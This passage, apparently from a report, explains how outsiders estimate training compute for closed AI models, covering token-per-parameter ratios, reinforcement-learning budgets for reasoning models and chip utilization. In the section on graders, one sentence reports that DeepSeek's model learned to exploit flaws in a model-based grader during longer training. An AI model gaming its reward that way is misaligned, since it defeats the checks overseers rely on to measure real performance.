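Later work treats 20 as a rough figure. Meta fitted its own scaling laws and chose about 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, which it considers approximately compute-optimal. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the narrow confidence intervals in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. The recommended model size also depends on the formula used to predict error. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) compares two formulas whose recommendations agree only over a small range of compute.

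Mixture-of-experts models change the optimum more, and the useful ratio for them is tokens per active parameter. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested these models with up to 98% of the experts inactive for each token. For the same compute, sparser models, meaning those with a larger share of inactive experts, had lower error. The best sparse models also had fewer active parameters than the best dense ones, which left compute for more tokens.

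In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found an effect in the same direction across more than 280 experiments, but it shrank as the budget grew. These ratios are their recommended tokens divided by their recommended active parameters.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best tokens per parameter, dense | Best tokens per active parameter, 32 experts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
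| 10²⁰ | 5.7 | 37 | 6.5× |
| 10²¹ | 5.1 | 20 | 4.0× |
| 10²² | 4.7 | 11 | 2.4× |

If the same formula held at larger budgets, the difference would disappear at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the 3.3 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-V3. Abnar and colleagues did not see the difference shrink as budgets grew, but their largest budget was only 10²¹ FLOP. The two teams also built their experts differently, and neither study approaches the scale of a frontier run. Even the dense optimum here is about 5, a quarter of Hoffmann's figure, so the answer depends heavily on the data and setup.

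Hardware also limits how sparse a model can usefully be. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that for a given number of FLOP, the sparsest model considered always had the lowest predicted error. On a real cluster, very sparse models get fewer useful operations out of each chip, so the best model was less sparse. The optimal number of tokens per parameter for a closed model therefore depends on its sparsity, which depends partly on the lab's hardware.

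### What open developers do

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
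| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| Trinity Mini | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 3,300 |
| Trinity Nano | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 10,000 |

The Trinity models come from the American company Arcee AI, which gives these figures in its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Meta states in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it trained its smaller models for much longer than is compute-optimal because this makes them perform better for the same running cost.

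The number of tokens varies by a factor of only 3.3 across the table, while the ratio varies by a factor of about 260. Developers seem to collect as much good text as they can and use most of it for every model, whatever its size. It is therefore safer to estimate a closed model's training compute using the token counts of open models from the same period than using their ratios.

### When the analyst knows the size

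Suppose an analyst concludes from a closed model's price and speed that it has 100 billion active parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it trained on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At DeepSeek-V3's 400 tokens per parameter, it trained on 40 trillion:

6 × 10¹¹ × (4 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second estimate is 20 times the first. The first is far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the second is well above it. Using another model's token count instead, from 15 trillion for Llama 3 to 33 trillion for V4-Pro, gives 0.9 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of only 2.2×.

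Estimating training tokens from a ratio of tokens to parameters also magnifies any error in the model's estimated size. If a model has N parameters and r training tokens per parameter, it trained on r × N tokens and its compute is 6 × r × N². An analyst who overestimates N by a factor of 2, which Erdil considered quite possible for GPT-4o, overestimates the compute by a factor of 4. With a borrowed token count, the same mistake would make the compute estimate too high by a factor of 2.

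Vladimir Nesov, who made the hardware-based estimate of GPT-4o's compute, keeps the ratio but adjusts it for sparsity. He starts from about 40 tokens per parameter, the optimum implied by Llama 3.1 405B. From Abnar and colleagues' charts, he takes a multiplier of 3 for a model that uses about one in 8 of its parameters for each token, and 6 for one that uses about one in 30. This raises the optimum to 120 or 240 tokens per active parameter. The model with 100 billion active parameters would then take 7.2 × 10²⁴ or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

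Developers are moving toward sparser models, so the suitable multiplier is probably rising. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 uses one in 11 of its parameters for each token, and its successor uses one in 19, according to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026). DeepSeek went from one in 18 with V3 to one in 33 with V4-Pro.

Nesov estimates that DeepSeek overtrained V3 by a factor of about 2, while the rule of 20 gives a factor of 20. The adjustment assumes that the effect Abnar and colleagues saw at 10²¹ FLOP still holds at budgets thousands of times larger. If the effect fades as it does in Ludziejewski and colleagues' results, V3's optimum is nearer 40 tokens per active parameter, and DeepSeek overtrained it by a factor of about 10. The adjustment also estimates only the optimal amount of training, so it underestimates the compute of any model that a lab overtrained on purpose.

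### When the analyst knows the capability

The error is much smaller for an analyst who estimates compute from benchmark scores, because overtraining wastes only part of the extra compute. To see how much, suppose that the exponents α and β in Hoffmann's formula both equal a. If a developer multiplies the optimal tokens per parameter by R while keeping compute fixed, N falls by a factor of √R and D rises by the same factor. To get back to the original error, the developer needs more compute by this factor:

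penalty = [(R^(a/2) + R^(−a/2)) ÷ 2]^(2/a)

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28. At their midpoint, a = 0.31, 20-fold overtraining requires about twice as much compute. Nesov uses a simpler rule of thumb, the cube root of R, which gives 2.7 times. The true figure may be higher than the formula's, since Sardana and colleagues found that very long training helps less than the formula predicts.

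In the example, suppose the true compute is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter would have been optimal. The model then performs like a compute-optimal one trained with 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who compared its scores with those of compute-optimal models would underestimate its training compute by a factor of 2 to 2.7, rather than a factor of 20.

An overtrained reference model causes the opposite error. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 49 times as many tokens per parameter as Llama 3.1 405B. An analyst who used only the 8B model as a reference would overestimate the compute of a closed model trained like the 405B model by a factor of about 3.7, the cube root of 49.

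More efficient training methods can hide the effect of overtraining. If the closed lab's methods are 3 times as efficient as the reference models', an analyst working from its scores would overestimate its compute by 3×, which roughly cancels the 2.7× underestimate. The compute estimate would be about right, but the analyst would be wrong about both the lab's methods and its choice of model size.

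Capability is also a poor guide to size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses 8 or 16 billion active parameters and performs on par with V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion. DeepSeek partly attributes this to better selection of training data. An analyst who used V4-Pro to infer the newer model's size from its scores would get a figure 3 to 6 times too high.

### Why a thrifty lab can look wasteful

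Training efficiency counts only training compute, so a lab looks less efficient if it uses more compute in training to save compute in use. In Sardana and colleagues' example, a developer uses 29% more training compute to reach the same quality but cuts its total compute by 28%.

V4-Flash's saving over V3 was 1.3×, where the trend predicted about 6×. V4-Flash's heavier overtraining explains some of this shortfall, but not most of it. By the cube-root rule, the overtraining reduced the saving by a factor of 1.8, so without it the saving might have been about 2.4×.

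Overtraining can also bias trends based on model families. Meta trained all the Llama 3 models on about the same number of tokens, so the smallest were the most overtrained. Because the smallest models get less out of their compute than they could, capability appears to rise faster with compute than it does along the compute-optimal line. Under the penalty formula's assumptions, prediction error above the floor would fall about 30% faster. The slope k would then be too high, and the yearly saving that Ho and colleagues derive from it would be too low.

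That makes Llama 3.1's unusually low slope even harder to explain. One possible reason is that Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones after pre-training. Better small models would flatten the line, perhaps enough to outweigh the effect of overtraining.

Models differ in compute efficiency by more than overtraining is likely to explain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that, after allowing for developer and release date, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as the one at the 10th. Overtraining alone would make smaller models look less efficient, but developers of smaller models tended to look more efficient, although this result was not statistically significant. GPT-4.5 also looked inefficient next to OpenAI's other models. The paper suggests that developers may find it easier to experiment with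 and optimize small models.

### What is known about closed labs' token counts

Closed labs used to publish their models' parameter counts and training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues list five large models from 2020 to 2022, including GPT-3, Gopher and Google's LaMDA, that were trained on 0.5 to 1.7 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla, also a closed model, was trained on 20.

The evidence for GPT-4 is secondhand. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the blogger tmychow, cites reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, or about 46 tokens per active parameter. The formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from these figures, close to the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ implied by the reported chips and training time. This agreement supports the figures only if the reports have separate sources. Nesov works from slightly different numbers and estimates that the optimum for such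 a model is about 110 tokens per active parameter. If so, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about half the optimal number of tokens per active parameter, which reduced its effective compute by a factor of about 1.3.

OpenAI's next models were smaller, which suggests that it moved toward overtraining. If GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters, as Erdil estimated, and trained on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B, it had 78 tokens per active parameter if all its parameters were active, or about 310 if a quarter were. Both ratios are higher than GPT-4's 46, but they are based on Meta's token count. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on 30 trillion tokens, the ratios and the training compute would be about twice as high, but an outsider would infer the same model size from its price and speed.

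## How is reinforcement-learning compute in closed reasoning models estimated?

The estimates so far multiply a model's active parameters by the amount of text it processes in pre-training. They leave out reinforcement learning, which hardly mattered while pre-training took about 100 times as much compute as everything after it. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first *reasoning model*. Such models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The model generates the text it learns from at this stage, so outsiders cannot infer how much compute the stage took from the model's size or training data.

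### Counting the arithmetic of an attempt

In reinforcement learning, a lab pays for the attempts the model writes as well as for the updates that follow, so the compute is roughly:

RL compute = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × active parameters × 10

A task counts again each time the lab reuses it. The 10 operations per active parameter for each token come from three steps. Writing the token takes about 2. Many recipes then run an older copy of the model over the attempt, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it, which takes another 2. The update takes 6, as in pre-training. If a lab makes several updates from the same attempts, each update takes 6.

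DeepSeek published enough detail to fill in most of the formula. Before R1, it made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pre-trained V3. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or 5.32 million attempts in all. From a chart of response lengths, Epoch AI put the average attempt at about 4,000 tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so:

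5.32 × 10⁶ × 4,000 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 10 ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 0.24% of the compute for V3's pre-training. The average length is the least certain input. DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap after step 8,200, when the responses became much longer. Even if every attempt had reached its cap, the total would be only 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. The factor of 10 is also a little low for V3, whose compressed record of earlier tokens takes extra arithmetic to expand when the text is long. Epoch AI counts 4 operations for writing each token instead of 2, which would raise the factor to 12.

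### What the first estimate of R1 got wrong

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how many questions it used per training step or how many attempts the model made at each. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, written soon afterwards, took both numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions and 64 attempts at each. That makes 65,536 attempts per step, 128 times the true number. The resulting estimate was about 2 trillion tokens, 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP and $1 million. Epoch AI called this its biggest source of uncertainty, but it considered an error of a factor of 2.

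DeepSeek published the actual cost in September 2025, with the version of its paper that appeared in *Nature*.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that this cost is in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model. The figure also excludes trials that DeepSeek ran on older chips with a 30-billion-parameter model.

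Epoch AI's $1 million estimate was therefore 3.4 times too high for the whole project, and 5 times too high compared with R1-Zero alone. Its compute estimate was about 80 times too high. The dollar estimate was much closer because a second error partly offset the first. Epoch AI assumed that the chips would run at 23% of their peak 8-bit speed during reinforcement learning, as they had in V3's pre-training. The published recipe and GPU-hours imply about 1.4%. Epoch AI had considered a utilization of 5% and dismissed it as unrealistic.

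The figure is low because generating text keeps chips much less busy than pre-training does, the longest attempts in a batch hold up the rest, and DeepSeek's software had to move models on and off the chips between generating, grading and updating. Denain and Wu allow for this in their cost estimates but are unsure by how much. Their main text assumes 5–20% utilization for reinforcement learning, and their appendix assumes 1–10%. R1-Zero reached about 2.2% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the measure they use, so it falls within only the appendix's range.

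The share of compute that went to reinforcement learning can mean a share of operations or of GPU-hours. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 0.24% as many operations as V3's pre-training but 3.8% as many GPU-hours. An analyst who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed the 35% utilization typical of pre-training would estimate 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 16 times too many.

### Other open recipes

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports that Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours on reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 405B. That is close to R1's chip time and about 0.5% of what Meta used to train the original model. Epoch AI converted the chip time to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilization. At R1-Zero's utilization, it would be nearer 10²² FLOP.

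Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning used far less compute for reinforcement learning. Its training lasted 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generated about 460 million tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for pre-training.

Both models still scored well, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1. Before reinforcement learning, the developers had fine-tuned them on solutions written by other reasoning models. Nvidia used R1, and Microsoft used OpenAI's o3-mini. An outsider therefore can't infer from a high score that a lab used much reinforcement learning.

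Later Chinese models used more post-training compute than R1. MiniMax reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning for its M1 model took 512 H800 chips three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is nearly twice R1's total. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pre-training cost. R1's share was about 5.5%, measured in GPU-hours.

DeepSeek's 10% figure, which compares post-training with pre-training, is probably a share of chip time or money rather than of operations. A tenth of V3's pre-training operations is 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours at R1-Zero's utilization, well over the 2.7 million that pre-training took. The figure covers all post-training, so it would be an upper limit on what the company spent on reinforcement learning, but only if the actual budget was close to 10%.

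### From o1 to o3 and Grok 4

OpenAI has disclosed the ratio of o3's training compute to o1's, but no absolute figure. At the launch of o3 in April 2025, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against training compute. On this chart, the final version of o3 has 10 times the compute of o1. OpenAI's presenters did not say which compute the chart measured, but Epoch AI concludes that it was almost certainly reinforcement learning alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about 25% of the problems, which it could not have done if that were its total training compute.

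R1 is the obvious starting point for turning a ratio into an estimate, because its scores are close to o1's. Multiplying the published R1 total by 10 gives about 1.5 million GPU-hours for o3, or $3 million at DeepSeek's rate. That may well be too low. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1. Most of the gap is probably markup, but o1 is probably also the larger model, so each token it generated in training would have taken more compute. OpenAI might have needed fewer attempts because it had worked on reasoning models for longer, or it might have been less careful with chips because it had so many.

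In his January 2025 essay discussing V3, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He did not tie either figure to a model. DeepSeek's $294,000 falls between the two.

The revision of R1 also changes how much room the labs had to grow. Epoch AI argued that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude below the largest training runs, which exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, because two open models, R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had already used more than 10²³. Both now look closer to 10²², which leaves about ten times more room in operations than Epoch AI thought. The room in chip time, the resource that limits a lab, changes little.

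xAI's disclosure points to a much larger share. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), reproduces a chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 that shows pre-training and reinforcement learning at about the same size. xAI trained the model on 200,000 GPUs. But the chart's meaning depends on what xAI was measuring. Suppose Grok 4's pre-training took as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the two stages were equal in operations, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁶. If they were equal in chip time, the midpoints of Denain and Wu's two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning would give totals of 6.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶, is easier to square with equal chip time.

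### How the assumed share drives the GPT-5 estimate

OpenAI has not published a chart of GPT-5's reinforcement-learning compute, so Ord infers it from how many tokens the models need to reach the same score. o1 needs about 3 times as many tokens as o3, and o3 needs about 3 times as many as GPT-5 on a software-engineering test and a test of graduate-level science. Since o3 used 10 times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1, Ord thinks GPT-5 plausibly used 10 times as much as o3.

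Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute assumes the share instead. It takes reinforcement learning to be between 10% and 200% of pre-training and arrives at a median of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for both together:

total = pre-training compute × (1 + share)

The midpoint of the assumed range, on a logarithmic scale, is a share of about 45%. If the median corresponds to that share, GPT-5's pre-training took about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. Keeping pre-training at about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and changing only the share gives these totals.

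| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 200% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000% | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

The total varies by a factor of 2.7 across Epoch AI's range, which is modest for this field. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, which implies about 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-5 and therefore a share near the top of the range.

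Open recipes provide the only outside check on the ratio of reinforcement-learning to pre-training compute, and it is a shaky one. Suppose o1 took as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero and GPT-5 took 100 times as much as o1, following Ord. Under the published R1-Zero recipe, GPT-5's reinforcement learning would then take 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 2% of pre-training compute. If OpenAI's models have 200 billion active parameters, Erdil's figure for a GPT-4o that uses all its parameters, each token takes 5.4 times as much compute and the ratio rises to about 12%.

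With Epoch AI's first estimate of R1, the same two shares would have been about 180% and 960%. At 960%, GPT-5 would have taken about as much compute as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less. So a wrong guess about one open model's batch size can change the estimate for a closed model by a factor of nine.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of chip costs than of operations. At 45% of pre-training operations, it makes up 31% of GPT-5's training operations. At the midpoints of Denain and Wu's utilization ranges, it would make up about half of chip costs, or three quarters with the ranges in their appendix.

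Epoch AI also explains why OpenAI would have stopped at that point. Reinforcement learning needs many good tasks and many trial runs, which take longer on a bigger model, and OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release something. One estimate puts the growth in compute for this stage at 10× every four months. Epoch AI doubted that this could last much more than a year, because by then the stage would have to draw on the whole training budget.

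### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord's argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the AIME score against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer, both on a logarithmic scale. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while the same increase in compute for answering raised it from about 20% to 80%.

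The slope for reinforcement-learning compute is about half the slope for compute used in answering, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much of that compute, compared with 100 times as much compute for answering. The o3 chart is consistent with this, since o1 and o3 together span a 10,000-fold range and go from about 26% to 88%.

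Ord then compares reinforcement learning with pre-training. Two earlier studies estimated that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in the compute it uses to answer. Matching that gain through reinforcement learning would take twice as many factors of ten, or a million-fold increase. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute, so one more step of that size through reinforcement learning would take a million times more reinforcement-learning compute.

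Early increases in reinforcement-learning compute added little to total training compute because the starting amount was so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by about 9%. When the two are equal, as they may have been for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly 10. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before further scaling would greatly increase total compute.

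Two months earlier, Epoch AI had written that tripling the compute for the new kind of post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and that about $2 million of this post-training could replace roughly $180 million of pre-training. By Ord's conversion, tripling reinforcement-learning compute is only as useful as multiplying pre-training compute by about 1.4.

Much of this disagreement is about which stage of reinforcement learning to measure. Initial reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of reasoning, and Ord agrees that this brought large gains. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet with its reasoning successor, 3.7 Sonnet, he found that most of the improvement came from using about 30 times as many tokens. At equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Epoch AI's figure includes the benefit of those longer answers, while Ord's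 10,000× describes reinforcement learning after that initial stage.

Another reply is that using a third as many tokens per answer is worth a lot to a company with many users. Suppose pre-training and reinforcement learning each cost one unit. Ten times as much reinforcement learning adds nine units and cuts the cost of serving users by two thirds, so it saves money overall if serving them would otherwise have cost more than 13.5 units, about seven times the original training cost. Ord notes that frontier labs already spend more on serving users than on training, but does not say how much more.

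Some readers dispute Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled. They point out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on a test of real software problems, a gain comparable to those from earlier increases in scale. Ord replies that the improvement felt much smaller than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though he accepts that this is partly subjective.

The largest gap in Ord's evidence is that the training curves cover only one mathematics competition and one company. They also reflect OpenAI's methods from 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of the progress in reasoning models came from better data and algorithms. If so, a curve drawn with fixed methods would understate what a lab can achieve. Closed models improved a great deal in 2026, but the labs have not published the figures that would show whether this took the enormous increases in compute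 that Ord's rule implies.

### Why open recipes may not transfer

R1's recipe used about 80,000 short, self-contained problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. Most took little compute to grade, because a program could compare the answer with a known one or run the code against tests.

Closed labs also train models to carry out long tasks with tools, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task in one test suite. Ord guesses in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that the model would write about a million of these. If R1-Zero's 5.32 million attempts had each been a million tokens long, its reinforcement learning would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 60% as much as V3's pre-training. A closed lab might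 make far fewer attempts at each task, but the number is unknown.

Tool use adds chip time that the formula doesn't include. The model has to read whatever a tool returns, and the chips may sit idle while a program runs or a web page loads. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* describes the infrastructure needed for reinforcement learning as quite different from pre-training's. A utilization figure from R1 could be too high for a lab that trains mostly on tasks that use tools, or too low for one that has since built better software.

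Grading also takes more compute when there is no answer to check against. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a grader for general requests that has the same architecture as R1. Reading an attempt with this grader adds about 2 operations per parameter to the 10 in the formula, or 20%. DeepSeek used such grading only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because longer training led the model to exploit the grader's flaws. If a closed lab's grader is as large as the model and writes a judgment as long as the attempt, grading adds about 40%.

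The model may also learn less per operation from long tasks. Ord estimates that late in pre-training each token provides about 3 bits of new information. A task that the model either passes or fails provides at most one bit, however many tokens the attempt takes. At a million tokens per attempt, the model gets less than a millionth as much information per token as in pre-training.

Ord cautions that these are only ceilings, and that a bit about success on a useful task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a web page. For example, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 5.32 million attempts, which were graded for correctness and format and so supplied at most about a megabyte of information.

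## What changes when an efficiency figure moves between chips, number formats and clusters?

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning looked much larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP because it kept the chips less busy. Two pre-training runs can also match in one measure but differ in the other if the labs use different chips, number formats or clusters, so a tenfold saving in FLOP may be a much smaller saving in GPU-hours or dollars.

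A recent example is Beam, an open mixture-of-experts model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 23.4 billion active parameters, and Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 20.2 days, not counting 1.7 days when it used the cluster for other work.

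| | DeepSeek-V3 | Beam | Beam ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million (H800) | 2.98 million (GB300) | 1.1 |
| Cost at $2 per H800-hour and $4 per GB300-hour | $5.3 million | $11.9 million | 2.2 |

The $4 price is only an illustration, but a newer and faster chip costs more to rent. The GB300's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 2.3 times the H800's, but Reflection needed slightly more chip time than DeepSeek for the same number of operations.

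### Why Llama and V3 both come out at 35%

The H100 and the H800 have the same 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). Dividing each run's operations by what its chips could have done at that peak gives the utilization:

Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 35%

DeepSeek-V3: 3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 35%

In the post that Willison quotes, Karpathy described the 11-fold gap in GPU-hours as "~11X less compute". That was right only because the two labs happened to get the same speed out of each chip, so the gap came almost entirely from a difference in the number of operations.

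That match is partly a coincidence. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and V3 reached only 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s. The result also depends on which operations the analyst counts. For the same training speed, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives both 39% and 44% of the 16-bit peak.

| Operations counted | Per token (billion) | Speed per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
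|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 | 342 TFLOP/s | 35% | 17% |
| Also attention from each token to earlier ones | 250 | 385 TFLOP/s | 39% | 19% |
| Also attention to later tokens, which training ignores | 280 | 432 TFLOP/s | 44% | 22% |

The formula estimates training compute as 6 operations per active parameter per token, but Wang and colleagues say the constant can range from 5 to 8 depending on the model. It is 6.8 for V3, which uses 250 billion operations per token on 37 billion active parameters, and 6.04 for Llama 3.1 405B by Zhao and colleagues' count. The formula therefore understates V3's compute slightly more than Llama's.

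Meta and DeepSeek also treat lost time differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 41% utilization on 16,000 chips while the job was running. Faults, bugs and maintenance stopped the job 466 times in one 54-day period, but Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Multiplying 41% by 90% gives 37%, the same utilization that Erben and colleagues' detailed count of Llama's operations implies over Meta's total GPU-hours.

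DeepSeek's total seems to leave out lost time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. If DeepSeek lost 10% of its time, as Meta may have, the actual total was nearer 3 million GPU-hours and average utilization was about 31%.

### What an 8-bit or 4-bit operation is worth

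V3's 8-bit numbers are faster to multiply than 16-bit ones but less precise, and 4-bit numbers are faster and less precise still. A 4-bit number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

As with V3's 8-bit numbers, software gives each small block, here 16 or 32 neighboring numbers, a shared scale factor. If the largest number in a block is 10, one of the rules in Hu (2026), *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, sets the scale so that the 4-bit value 1 stands for 2.67. The 10 then rounds to 10.67, a 3 to 2.67, and a 0.5 to 0.

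In theory, 4-bit arithmetic should be four times as fast as 16-bit. Hu measured the real gain on Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, training an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 design:

| Format and software | Tokens per second per chip | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 18,800 | 1× |
| 4-bit, Nvidia's standard software | 27,600 | 1.5× |
| 4-bit, Hu's fastest version | 37,900 | 2.0× |

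Much of the theoretical gain from 4-bit training disappears because the chip also has to compute the scales and rearrange the numbers. The model learns slightly less, too. In Hu's runs of up to 160 billion tokens, the training error ended 0.9% to 2.1% higher with various 4-bit methods than with 16-bit. In a much longer test in Nvidia's own *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit closely tracked an 8-bit version.

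An operation in a shorter format takes less chip time than a 16-bit one but contributes nearly as much to training, so FLOP is a reasonable unit for comparing runs in different formats. The formula 6 × active parameters × training tokens doesn't include number format, so a database that uses it counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

A chip has a different peak in each number format, so chip databases need a convention. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) measures labs' fleets in "H100-equivalents" based on 8-bit peaks, so one Nvidia GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100s. Engineers reporting on training runs often use the 16-bit peak instead, even when they trained in another format. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) does this for its 8-bit runs, with the caveat that the results do not measure utilization of the 8-bit peak.

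An estimate can use either the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak, as long as the utilization is relative to the same peak. Mixing them causes a factor-of-two error. The earlier estimate of 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 assumed 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak, and applying 35% to the 8-bit peak would double it.

Shorter number formats also widen the range of plausible utilization. One of Hu's 4-bit runs reached 86% of the 16-bit peak, while the same model reached about 44% in 16-bit. An analyst who assumes 35% utilization for a closed lab that trains in 4-bit could therefore underestimate its compute by half or more. However, Hu's model was small and had no mixture of experts to slow it down.

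### Links between chips

The H800 is slower than the H100 only in NVLink, the fast connection between chips in a server, which Nvidia cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek worked around this by not splitting individual matrix multiplications across chips, which needs the fastest links, and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. It also reserved up to 20 of each H800's processing units for communication, leaving fewer for arithmetic.

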